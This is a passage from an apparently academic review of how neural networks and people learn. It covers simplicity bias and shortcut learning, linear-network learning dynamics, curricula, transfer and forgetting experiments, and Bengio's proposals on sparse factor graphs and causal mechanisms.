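The theorems and experiments in favour of simplicity mostly concern generalisation to new data from the same source as the training data. When the source changes, a preference for simplicity can hurt. Suppose a network has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs appear in front of water, so the background is an easy clue that predicts the label well. A network that relies on it fails on a duck in a field, which a person would recognise from its body.

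*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to predict when a network will rely on such a shortcut. A rule's total description length is the number of bits needed to state it plus the bits it wastes on each example. Suppose the background rule takes 50 bits to state and wastes 0.3 bits per photograph, while the body-shape rule takes 500 bits and wastes 0.05. The totals are equal at 450 ÷ 0.25 = 1,800 photographs. The background rule has the shorter total description until that point, after which the body-shape rule does. The same arithmetic applies to the coin with 7 heads in 10.

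The test of this prediction used handwritten digits that networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. Each image had three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that usually went with the right answer, and a small watermark that was very informative but required the network to memorise many patterns. In one set of tests, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In another, they moved from shape to the watermark as the data grew, so more data made them less reliable on images where the watermark meant something else. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sharp switch.

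The result is impressive, but Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's complexity from how many examples the same kind of network needed to learn it, so a "simple" rule here is one that such a network learns quickly. Networks also tend to learn simple rules first within a single training run. The experiment shows that networks trade simplicity against accuracy as the theory predicts, but not that people would rank the rules in the same order of complexity. If a bird's shape is simpler for people than the texture behind it, and the reverse is true for networks, both could follow the same principle and still disagree about nearly every picture.

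Some researchers respond to shortcuts by building in a preference against simple solutions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that because evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, a trivial solution to one of them probably works only on the training data. The method first trains a small, weak network, treats the examples it can solve as suspect, and gives them less weight when training a larger network. The paper still accepts Occam's razor as a sensible general rule and recommends the prior only for problems that have long resisted simple solutions. An engineer therefore has to judge how hard a problem is before deciding whether to favor or distrust a simple answer.

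## Learning simple rules first and reusing old knowledge

An untrained network's simplicity bias affects which function it is likely to learn. Training also has a characteristic order. A network that starts from small weights learns the strongest pattern in its data first and can take much longer to learn the weaker ones. People often learn a general rule before its exceptions, which looks similar. Researchers can test the resemblance closely by giving a person and a network the same examples in the same order.

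### Why the strongest pattern comes first

The clearest explanation comes from linear networks, whose units pass on their total input unchanged. Adding a hidden layer to such a network doesn't let it compute anything new, so it cannot solve hard problems. But it still learns through long plateaus and sudden improvements, and the equations that describe its learning are simple enough to solve, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

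Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, an ostrich, a sardine and a shark, and each animal has its own input unit. Four properties (feathers, a beak, legs and lungs) have the value +1 for the birds and −1 for the fish. A fifth, large size, is +1 for the ostrich and the shark and −1 for the other two. The data contain two independent patterns, bird against fish and large against small. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in matrix algebra, finds such patterns in any table and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. In this table, a pattern's strength is the square root of the number of entries it accounts for, so the bird–fish pattern, with 16 entries, has strength 4, and the size pattern, with 4 entries, has strength 2.

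Each pattern passes through two adjustable weights in a row, *a* into the hidden layer and *b* out of it. The network has learned the pattern when the product *ab* equals the singular value *s*. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the other weight:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

Here *t* counts passes through the data and *τ* is 1 divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. If both weights are tiny, both hardly move, even though the error is large. This causes the plateau. If they start out equal, the product *u* = *ab* follows

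$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u)$$

Like an epidemic, *u* grows in proportion to its own size until it nears its limit. Solving the equation gives the time at which a pattern reaches half its final strength from a starting value *u*<sub>0</sub>:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a starting value of 0.001, the bird–fish pattern is half learned after 1,037 passes, when the size pattern has reached 3% of its final strength. The size pattern is half learned after 1,900 passes, when the bird–fish pattern is 99.9% complete. For a long period in between, the network separates birds from fish but gives nearly the same answer about size for all four animals.

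This order depends on the hidden layer. Without that layer, each pattern would have a single weight, and the equation would be *τ* d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*. Every pattern would be half learned after 693 passes, whatever its strength.

The exact solution assumes that the inputs don't overlap and that the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with each other. In simulations, linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. A nonlinear network on the same task did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. They also cite earlier work in which the same dynamics reproduced aspects of how infants' broad concepts divide into narrower ones. *Neural networks* (2023), a later review, reports that training settings derived from linear networks also work well for nonlinear ones.

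A pattern's strength depends on how much of the data it accounts for, not on its description length. Simplicity and strength often go together, as in a short rule that covers most cases, but a short rule that covers only a few rare cases would be learned late.

### Rich and lazy regimes

The strongest-first order also requires small starting weights. Small weights put a network in the rich regime, in which training reshapes its internal representations. Large weights put it in the lazy regime, in which training barely changes those representations. The hidden layer of a lazy network already spreads the inputs out in many arbitrary directions, and the output layer learns to combine these directions. The network therefore learns much like one without a hidden layer, and its error falls smoothly from the start.

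*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) illustrates the difference between rich and lazy networks with the "exclusive or" problem, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. No network without a hidden layer can solve it. In a rich network, the weights into the hidden units turn until they point at the four possible input combinations. In a lazy network, they keep pointing in arbitrary directions. Both networks solve the problem, but the lazy one learns it much faster. Its many directions also make it easy to learn a new rule on top of the old representation. Rich networks have fewer directions, which reflect the structure of the task, and they usually generalise better.

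Brain recordings show signs of both lazy and rich learning. Single neurons in monkeys often respond to mixtures of cues and choices, as in a lazy network. But when monkeys learned to sort the same pictures in two ways, 29% of the neurons recorded in prefrontal cortex were active for only one way of sorting and 2% were active for both, which suggests a rich network adapted to the task. Starting weights cannot fully explain this pattern in brains, and Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield suggest pressure to save energy as another reason.

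### Teaching the rule before the exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared learning order in people and networks. Their 207 participants sorted eight cartoon bugs into good and bad by trial and error. The bugs varied in wings, body pattern and antennae. One feature gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. This is one of the six kinds of category that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested in 1961.

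Everyone saw 240 bugs in five blocks of 48, including 60 exceptions, and received feedback after each answer. The share of exceptions rose in equal steps from zero in the first block to half in the last for 72 people, fell from half to zero for another 72, and stayed at a quarter for the remaining 63. A test without feedback followed. For each block, the researchers worked out which strategy best fitted each person's answers, such as following the rule alone, following the rule with its exceptions, or guessing.

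They then trained 207 small networks, each on the exact sequence one participant had seen. The networks had 32 hidden units and small starting weights, and learned from one bug at a time.

| Share of exceptions during training | People using rule and exceptions at test | Networks using rule and exceptions | People using the rule alone | Networks using the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
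| Constant | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Falling | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

When the share of exceptions was constant, both people and networks also did worse than chance on the exceptions early in learning. People got 44% of them right in the first block. A learner that applies the main rule to every bug will get the exceptions wrong, so these errors are a sign that it learned a simple rule first.

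Part of the resemblance comes from fitting. The researchers tried 35 combinations of learning rate and internal noise and kept the one whose accuracy best matched the human learning curves. They also fitted a lapse rate, which made 30% of the networks' answers random. Since the human curves covered all three training orders, the fit could have favoured networks that respond to order as people do. But in 34 of the 35 combinations, networks learned exceptions better with the rising order than with the constant one, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the fit.

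A network's strategy might also reflect only the final training block, which had no exceptions when their share fell and many when it rose. The researchers tested this by giving every network one more block, with 25% exceptions. The harm from the falling order disappeared, and the benefit from the rising order shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The human participants had no extra block, so what they saw last may also explain some of their poor results with the falling order.

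### Undoing early compression

Rubruck and colleagues attribute the benefit of a good curriculum to "unlearning". While a network learns the main rule, it compresses its representation of the bugs until all eight lie almost on one line, with the exceptions on the wrong side. The features that would identify the exceptions then produce almost no activity in the hidden layer. Weight changes are proportional to that activity, so the network recovers those features slowly, for the same reason that *a* and *b* grow slowly when both are near zero. On this account, a rising share of exceptions pushes the representation away from the line more strongly once the network has learned the rule.

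The networks' hidden layers gave some support. The participation ratio, which measures roughly how many independent directions the layers' representations of the eight bugs occupy, averaged 2.37 after the rising order and 2.27 after the constant one. The difference was small, but networks with a higher ratio learned the exceptions much better (a correlation of 0.70).

A second experiment tested a new prediction that, if a good curriculum works by undoing compression, it should help most when a learner starts with a more compressed representation. Before the main task, 1,027 people practised on different bugs, some using a rule about one feature and others using an "exclusive or" rule that required attention to two. In the matching networks, one-feature practice reduced the participation ratio to 1.09, compared with 2.93 after two-feature practice. The researchers fitted no new settings except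 lapse rates.

The prediction held for both kinds of learner. In the final training block, raising the share of exceptions increased the proportion of people using the full solution from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature practice, but only from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. The networks' accuracy on exceptions rose by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature practice and by 1.8 after two-feature practice. This is better evidence than the first experiment because the theory predicted a pattern that the researchers had not used for fitting.

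In a control experiment, the researchers froze the hidden layer and trained only the output weights. The type of practice then no longer mattered, as their theory implies, but the rising order still improved accuracy on exceptions by about 11 points, more than in the networks that could compress. The frozen networks also started with larger weights, so compression isn't the only difference between the two groups. Still, the result shows that a good curriculum can help a learner that has no compression to undo.

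The researchers could not see the participants' representations, so they used reaction times instead. From the third block on, people who saw a constant share of exceptions took longer over exceptions than over other bugs, which suggests they had begun to consider the other features. The rising order made people more accurate on the ordinary bugs but made the networks slightly less accurate on them. Earlier studies have often found that curricula help networks little or not at all.

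### Learning a second task and returning to the first

Old knowledge can speed up learning a new task, which is called transfer. New learning can also damage old knowledge, which is called interference, or catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. The study included 305 people in an original sample and a replication, and the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

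Participants learned where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Within a task, each plant's winter position was always the same angle from its summer position, for example 120° clockwise. After 120 trials of task A, participants learned task B, which had six new plants and an angle that was either the same as in task A or different by 30° or 180°. They then returned to the plants of task A, without feedback on winter positions.

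At the start of task B, people's accuracy on winter positions dropped least when the rule was the same as in task A and most when it differed by 180°. The effect size was 1.33, meaning that the gap between these two groups' averages was 1.33 times the typical spread within a group. The group whose rule changed by 30° also did better than the 180° group (effect size 0.93), but when it returned to task A, it was more likely to apply the rule from task B (effect size 0.53).

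Each participant had a matching linear network with a hidden layer. With a 30° change, the networks transferred well but forgot the first rule completely. With a 180° change, they transferred poorly but remembered the first rule. This is because of the task's geometry. A plant's correct answer consists of four numbers, two for each season's position. All the correct answers for one rule lie on a plane in this four-dimensional space, and the planes for two rules meet at half the angle between the rules. A 30° change tilts the plane by only 15°, so a network can adjust the pattern it already has, but this also shifts its answers for the old plants. A 180° change puts the new plane at right angles to the old one, so the network has to learn a new pattern almost from scratch, with a learning plateau like the first one, and the old pattern stays intact.

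People varied much more than networks. In the group with the 30° change, 38 people mostly used the new rule when they returned to task A, and 42 went back to the old one. Holton and colleagues call the former "lumpers" and the latter "splitters". They compare lumpers with networks that started with small weights (rich) and splitters with networks that started with large weights (lazy).

| Measure (accuracy from 0 to 1) | Lumpers | Rich networks | Splitters | Lazy networks | Effect size in people |
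|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when task B began | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.89 |
| Winter position of a plant that never had winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Summer positions, which must be memorised | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Lumpers were also worse at recalling whether a plant had been introduced in the first or second half of the study (75.5% against 90.2%). This fits the network results, since rich networks represented the plants of both tasks in almost the same plane of the hidden layer, while lazy networks kept them apart. The researchers defined the two groups by their interference, so agreement on interference is not evidence of a match, but agreement on the other measures was not guaranteed. Networks with other protections against forgetting, including modular ones, resembled the splitters less closely.

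The comparison has weaknesses. The networks went through each participant's trials 100 times. The scale of a network's starting weights has no known counterpart in the brain, and Holton and colleagues do not know whether people who are lumpers in this task would be lumpers in others. The networks show that one learning procedure, with a different setting for each type of person, could produce both profiles, but not that it does so in people.

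### When one task at a time helps people and harms networks

In Holton and colleagues' experiment, each task had its own plants. Forgetting should be worse when two tasks use the same inputs but require different answers. A mathematical analysis in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* found this combination catastrophic for both transfer and retention. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had already tested people and networks on such a pair of tasks in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*.

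About 200 people learned by trial and error which trees would grow in each of two gardens. Growth depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden. Some people did all the trials for one garden before starting on the other, some switched gardens every 20 trials, some switched every 2, and some had a random mixture. The test used new trees and mixed the gardens at random.

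People who had practised one garden at a time did best. They outperformed those who had practised the random mixture (effect size 0.47), even though they had switched gardens only once and the test resembled the mixture. People with mixed practice tended to use one compromise rule for both gardens, which works for trees that are both leafy and branchy, or neither.

Standard networks did the opposite. They reached almost perfect accuracy with mixed training, but when they trained on one task at a time, their accuracy on the first garden fell to chance after they learned the second. People and networks had the same task, so the task alone cannot explain the difference.

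The human advantage has limits. When Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues rotated the rules so that each depended on a combination of leaves and branches that is hard to put into words, accuracy was the same for all training orders. People who practised one garden at a time still separated the two rules better, but they made more random errors. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues, 2025), mixing two tasks harmed people's performance more when the tasks had similar structures than different ones.

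Prior knowledge may explain part of the difference between people and networks, since an adult has seen many trees and a standard network starts with no such experience. People who arranged pictures of the trees by leafiness and branchiness before the experiment gained more from practising one garden at a time. The researchers also trained a network to compress and reconstruct tree pictures, without any gardens, and then used its representation in the main task. This reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

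### Sluggish signals and a Hebbian step

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) reproduced the human pattern with two additions to a standard network in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*. In their model, two task units indicate which garden the current tree is for. The first addition makes these units sluggish, so that they carry over some of the previous signal:

$$\bar{c}_t=(1-\alpha)\,c_t+\alpha\,\bar{c}_{t-1}$$

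Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the true signal on trial *t*, and *α* sets how much of the earlier signals carries over. If *α* is 0.5, the first south trial after a long run of north trials has a signal that is half north and half south. With mixed training, the signal is blurred on most trials, and the network learns the same compromise rule that people do. When training covers one garden at a time, the signal is blurred only briefly after the switch.

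Sluggishness makes mixed training worse but does not prevent forgetting. The second addition prevents forgetting by alternating gradient descent with a Hebbian step, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The version the model uses, Oja's rule, also makes weights decay, and it drives them towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In this task, that direction is the difference between the gardens, so a hidden unit ends up with a positive weight from one task unit and a negative weight from the other. Because the activation function is ReLU, the unit outputs zero in one garden, where its total input is negative. Gradient descent does not change a unit's incoming weights when its output is zero, so the network keeps what it learned in the first garden while it trains in the second.

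When trained for as many trials as the people had, the model did better with one garden at a time than with mixed training, and its errors resembled theirs. The method needs a careful balance between the two kinds of learning, and the network forgets more as the training blocks get longer. According to the published version of the paper, the garden signal also has to be the largest source of variation in the input, unless some other mechanism identifies it first.

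Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues reached a similar explanation in *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) with a different task, training networks to rank faces by popularity and by competence. They manually assigned half the hidden units to each ranking, which stopped the forgetting. When they also made the control signal persist from one trial to the next, mixed training became harder, but training on one ranking at a time was hardly affected.

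These additions weaken the claim that people and networks share this principle, because standard networks do not show the human pattern without them. The two groups chose their additions from theories of the prefrontal cortex to explain a result they already knew, so reproducing that result is weak support. But persistent signals and the strengthening of connections between co-active units are general mechanisms that could apply to many tasks, not rules about trees or faces. Adding them would still leave a short list of principles. That list would gain support if the same two mechanisms, with the same settings, predicted people's performance on tasks the modellers had not seen.

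*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers a rival explanation that needs no special task units and is based on two ways one network can learn. In-context learning uses examples in the network's input and leaves its weights unchanged, while in-weight learning changes the weights and is prone to forgetting. The paper relates these to evidence that when succinct rules govern the tasks, people benefit from practising one task at a time, and that otherwise they benefit from mixed practice. This would fit Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues' finding that the advantage in accuracy vanished for rules that are hard to put into words.

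### What similar errors can show

Rubruck and colleagues write that biological systems do not learn by gradient descent. If they are right, similar errors in people and networks cannot show that both follow the same learning procedure, but could still show that both have some property that produces those errors. The equations for linear networks suggest what that property might be. To learn strong patterns first, a learner needs to pass each pattern through at least two adjustable connections that start weak, and to change each connection in proportion to the other's strength and to the remaining error. A brain might meet these conditions without using gradient descent.

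Very different models also learn a category's rule before its exceptions, including models with hand-written rules and exceptions and models that sort examples into as few clusters as they can. The early errors that people and networks both make on exceptions are therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The results on one-feature practice and on lumpers' memory for when they saw a plant are stronger evidence, because those predictions came from how networks represent a task. Practising one task at a time has opposite effects on people and networks, which counts against a shared mechanism, at least for standard networks.

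Brain measurements could settle more than further comparisons of errors. After people had learned the tree task one garden at a time, brain scans showed that parietal and prefrontal areas represented the two gardens on separate planes at right angles, similar to the hidden layer of a rich network. A recent mouse study that Holton and colleagues cite found less interference between two tasks in mice whose neural activity kept the tasks further apart. Nobody has yet made the corresponding recordings in human lumpers and splitters.

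## Assuming that only a few high-level variables interact at once

New learning overwrites old knowledge when both depend on the same weights. A learner would lose less if it could divide its knowledge so that any one change in the world concerned only a small part of it. Whether it can do so depends on how the world is structured. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017; revised 2019) assumes that each dependency between high-level variables involves only a few of them.

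### A small state drawn from a large one

Bengio's learner has a large unconscious state and a small conscious one. "Conscious" here means only that the learner could report the content in words, and Bengio leaves subjective experience aside. At each moment *t*, the learner combines a new observation *x<sub>t</sub>*, such as a camera image, with its previous unconscious state:

$$h_t=F(x_t,h_{t-1})$$

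*F* is a neural network, and *h<sub>t</sub>* describes everything the learner could attend to. An attention mechanism *C* then picks out a handful of elements to form the conscious state *c<sub>t</sub>*:

$$c_t=C(h_t,c_{t-1},m_{t-1},z_t)$$

The choice depends on the previous conscious state, on the memory *m* and on random noise *z*, which lets the learner explore several interpretations or plans from the same starting point. The conscious state can then enter memory:

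$$m_t=M(m_{t-1},c_t)$$

The broad idea comes from global workspace theory, on which the brain broadcasts a few selected contents to its specialised processes.

Bengio's example is a pile of blocks that may fall off a table. Nobody can predict where each block will land, so a learner that tried to predict every pixel of the next image would mostly fail. Predicting whether the pile will fall is much easier. To let the learner check its predictions, Bengio suggests a second network that scores how well an earlier conscious state agrees with the current unconscious one. That score alone cannot train the attention mechanism, which would learn to select things that are trivially predictable. Bengio suggests using the learner's success at its tasks and some pressure for variety, but leaves the right objective open.

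### Factor graphs

A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that a set of variables can take. A factor graph expresses it as a product of functions called factors, each of which depends on only some of the variables:

$$P(S)=\frac{\prod_j f_j(S_j)}{Z}$$

Here *S* is the set of all variables, *S<sub>j</sub>* is the subset that factor *f<sub>j</sub>* connects, and *Z* is the sum of the product of the factors over all combinations of variable values. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The graph has a circle for each variable, a square for each factor, and lines from each square to the circles it connects.

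Goyal and Bengio use the example "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". A factor graph of this sentence has one circle for dropping the ball, one for the ball being on the ground, and a square between them for the factor that connects them. Suppose we add a third circle for a thud and a second factor connecting it to the ball being on the ground. Let each factor equal 9 when its two variables agree (both true or both false) and 1 when they disagree. The product of the factors is 81 when all three variables are true, and the products for all eight combinations add up to 200, so the probability that all three are true is about 0.41. If I drop the ball, the probability of a thud is 82%, although no factor connects the two directly.

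A factor graph is sparse if each factor connects few variables. If only a few high-level variables interact at once, a learner can use a sparse graph and has far fewer numbers to estimate. A full probability table for twenty yes-or-no variables needs 1,048,576 numbers, one for each combination, while thirty factors with three variables each need only 240.

Bengio also assumes that most factors are strong, meaning that some of their variables predict the others well. Goyal and Bengio point out that no comparable rule predicts one pixel in a photograph from three others. Sparsity therefore depends on the choice of variables, and the same scene can have sparse dependencies between its objects and dense ones between its pixels.

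This differs from an older goal in deep learning of finding statistically independent high-level variables. Forks and knives are not independent, since a sentence that mentions one is more likely to mention the other. Goyal and Bengio cite a study of image-generating networks whose top-level variables were independent by construction. A word or short phrase generally could not capture the meaning of those variables, but it could for many units in slightly lower layers.

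They also give two reasons for not using the usual causal diagram, in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Several separate rules may apply to the same variable, and this diagram would lump them into one. People also reason about quantities that determine each other, such as voltage and current.

The factor graph gives a reason for the conscious state to be small. If each factor connects only a few variables, a learner that reasons with one factor at a time needs to hold only those few. Goyal and Bengio suggest that evolution may have made people's knowledge sparse by limiting their working memory, which holds information for a short time.

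### Mechanisms that change one at a time

The proposal also has a causal part. A causal mechanism is the rule by which a variable's direct causes determine its value. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) sets out the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. In terms of description length, compressing the descriptions of all the mechanisms together saves no bits over compressing each separately. The variables can still depend strongly on one another.

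A further assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in distribution usually come from a change in only a few mechanisms. This holds only if the learner has divided its knowledge along causal lines. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rain, which causes people to open umbrellas. Suppose people open them on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days, and someone moves from a city where it rains on 20% of days to one where it rains on 60%.

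| Quantity | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability of an open umbrella if it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of an open umbrella if it is dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of an open umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Probability of rain if the umbrella is open | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of rain if the umbrella is closed | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The first three rows describe the situation completely, and so do the last three. After the move, a learner that stores the first three has to update only one number, while one that stores the last three has to update all of them.

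Bengio and colleagues distinguish this assumption about changes from the assumption that the graph is sparse. Either could be true without the other. For example, in a road network where each town connects to two neighbours, each dependency involves only a few towns, but a snowstorm can close all the roads at once.

### Nine parameters or ninety-nine

The gap widens when variables take more values. Suppose *A* causes *B* and each has ten possible values. *P*(*A*) has nine free parameters, because its ten probabilities must add up to 1. *P*(*B* | *A*) has nine for each value of *A*, or 90, which brings the total to 99. The reverse factorisation, *P*(*B*) and *P*(*A* | *B*), also has 99 parameters and fits data from a single distribution equally well.

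If only *P*(*A*) changes, the causal model has to relearn 9 parameters and the reverse model all 99. With *N* values, the numbers are *N* − 1 and *N*<sup>2</sup> − 1. The number of examples a learner needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it has to learn, so the causal model should adapt much faster. If *P*(*B* | *A*) changes instead, the causal model has to relearn 90 parameters and loses most of its advantage.

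Bengio and colleagues tested the first case with ten values per variable. They trained both models on plenty of data, changed *P*(*A*) at random, and let both adapt to new examples. Across 10,000 runs (100 starting distributions with 100 changes each), the causal model typically adapted faster. The difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the two models became equally good.

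The researchers then used adaptation speed to discover which variable is the cause. Their learner holds a degree of belief σ(*γ*) that *A* causes *B*, where σ is a function that turns any number *γ* into a value between 0 and 1. After each change of distribution, both models adapt to a few examples, and the learner adjusts *γ* by gradient descent with the slope

$$\sigma(\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma+\Delta)$$

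where Δ is the causal model's lead in predicting those examples, measured on a logarithmic scale. With a belief of 0.5 and a lead of 2, the slope is 0.5 − 0.88 = −0.38, so *γ* rises and the belief becomes stronger. The belief went from 50% to nearly 100% within 500 changes of distribution, for variables with 10 values and with 100. The learner did not know what had changed each time.

Counting parameters does not fully explain the result, because the standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and proves that when the cause's distribution changes, the squared distance is at least *K* times as large for the reverse model as for the causal one, where *K* is the number of values. This supports the original argument.

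The causal model can adapt more slowly than the reverse model when an intervention changes the effect directly. Le Priol and colleagues considered an intervention that gives *B* a new distribution regardless of *A*, as if people began opening umbrellas at random. Every row of the causal model's table then has to change to the new distribution, which is a large change if that distribution is extreme. The reverse model has to make that change only once, in *P*(*B*), and the rows of *P*(*A* | *B*) only have to become equal to *P*(*A*). In simulations with 20 values, the reverse model adapted faster to such interventions under one way of generating the starting distributions, and neither model had a consistent advantage under another. The causal model was still faster on average over an equal mix of changes to the cause and the effect.

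*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 10 and 20 variables. A separate small network predicted each variable from other variables. Some models could use all the other variables, some were given the true causal graph, and one had to learn the graph. All had the same number of parameters, and each was tested on predicting every variable after an unseen intervention on one of them.

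With little training data, the causal models did better than the models with no structure, and the gap grew when there were more variables or the graph was sparser. At 1,000 training examples, the average scores were similar, but models that used effects to predict causes could fail badly when the intervention was on the effect. For example, a model that infers rain from umbrellas will fail on a day when a shop hands open umbrellas to every passer-by. However, a model that received the links without their direction, and so used both causes and effects, had the best average score in every setting.

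The structured models adapted considerably faster to a few examples from the new distribution, and the causal ones were slightly faster than the rest. The causal models mainly updated the network for the variable that had changed. The models without structure made large updates to most of their networks, including those whose mechanisms had not changed. Ordinary training therefore did not produce local change by itself, at least in these small networks. Building it in helped, although the data were synthetic and the researchers supplied the variables.

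### How the world is, or how people talk

The evidence from people is mostly indirect. A sentence usually has one verb, one subject and a few other elements. People can reliably hold only a handful of items in working memory, and in 1956 George Miller estimated the limit at seven, plus or minus two. Goyal and Bengio add that people can often explain the source of a change in a single sentence, and that they coin a new word when existing ones aren't enough. Goyal and Bengio offer this as an observation about language, without an experiment on how people choose explanations.

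Sentences might be short because speech is slow and listeners have limited memory, in which case they would be short even if everything in the world depended on everything else. Goyal and Bengio's best answer is that short sentences predict so much. Without sparse dependencies, no sentence as short as the one about the ball could be so reliable. But speakers select what they say, and Bengio himself notes that a statement without much predictive power is not worth communicating. The reliability of sentences therefore shows that some of the world's dependencies are strong and sparse, not that most are. Goyal and Bengio accept a similar limit, applying the assumption only to knowledge that people can put into words, which excludes most of what someone knows about riding a bicycle.

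A second difficulty is that one can make almost any relation sparse by introducing more variables. For example, the total of twenty bills depends on twenty numbers, but with a running total, the same sum becomes nineteen additions that each connect only three quantities. New words can introduce intermediate variables in the same way. The assumption therefore has little content unless something also limits the number of variables, and a natural way to do that is to limit the length of the whole description.

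*Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) suggests that people have such a small working memory because a small one forces them to compress what they observe into abstractions. This limit may also force them to turn continuous brain activity into combinations of discrete elements, much like words. As evidence, the paper cites findings that people remember more items when the items follow a pattern, as one would expect if memory stores a compressed version.

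Bengio and Whitammer apply the idea to mathematical reasoning, where language models were still weak at the time. They describe a good body of theorems as a short one from which many other provable statements follow in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it improves this compression. The counterpart of the working memory limit would be a rule that each step of a proof may combine only a very small number of earlier statements. They propose testing whether such a rule helps, but report no experiment.

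There are also reasons to think sparsity isn't only a feature of speech. Any action happens at one place and time, so it can directly affect only a few things, and the rest of its effects follow from those. Some birds of the crow family reason well in new situations without human language, which Goyal and Bengio take as a sign that such abilities are older than language. But not every change comes from a single action. Moving to another country, which Goyal and Bengio treat as a different kind of change, may alter many things at once. Bengio recommends starting with learners that receive no language, since babies learn how objects behave without being taught in words. If those learners still arrived at sparse high-level variables, human speech could not be the reason for the sparsity.

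### Finding the variables

In the experiments with two, ten or twenty variables, the learner started with the variables already defined. A robot with a camera starts with pixels instead, and nearly all of them change when someone switches off a lamp. The change is local, affecting only one variable, only if the robot already represents the lamp as a variable.

Data from a single distribution cannot in general reveal the right variables. Suppose that *A* and *B* are independent and each follows a bell curve of the same width. Then (*A* + *B*)/√2 and (*A* − *B*)/√2 are also independent and follow bell curves of that width, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair to the other. If an intervention then raises the average of *A* by 2, only one variable changes in the original pair, while the averages of both variables in the other pair rise by about 1.4. A learner that assumes sparse changes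 would choose the original pair.

Bengio and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They mixed a cause and an effect by a rotation. The learner had to find the angle that undid the rotation and identify which recovered variable was the cause, using only adaptation speed as a guide. It succeeded, but the encoder, which turns observations into variables, had only one adjustable number, the angle, and the researchers describe it as the simplest possible encoder.

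Mathematicians call variables identifiable if enough data of the right kind would determine them. Exact recovery is usually out of reach, so *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes recovery up to reordering and rescaling:

$$Z_j=\psi_j\left(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

Here *Z*\* are the true variables, *Z* the learned ones, *π* a reordering and each *ψ<sub>j</sub>* a reversible function of one variable. For example, a learner succeeds in this sense if its third variable is temperature in Fahrenheit and the true model's first variable is temperature in Celsius. A weaker standard allows variables to be mixed within groups, such as the two coordinates of an object's position.

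Several theorems show that sparsity can make this possible. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) proves that a learner can recover hidden variables by fitting a model with a penalty on the number of links, if its actions affect only a few of the variables or if each variable depends on only a few earlier ones. When the variables are known, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) show in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that sparse changes identify the whole causal graph with high probability. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the graph between hidden variables from data gathered in varied environments, but each variable may remain mixed with some of its direct causes. All these results depend on restrictions. *Causal Discovery beyond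 Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that changes between environments can identify the variables only if the model limits what may change.

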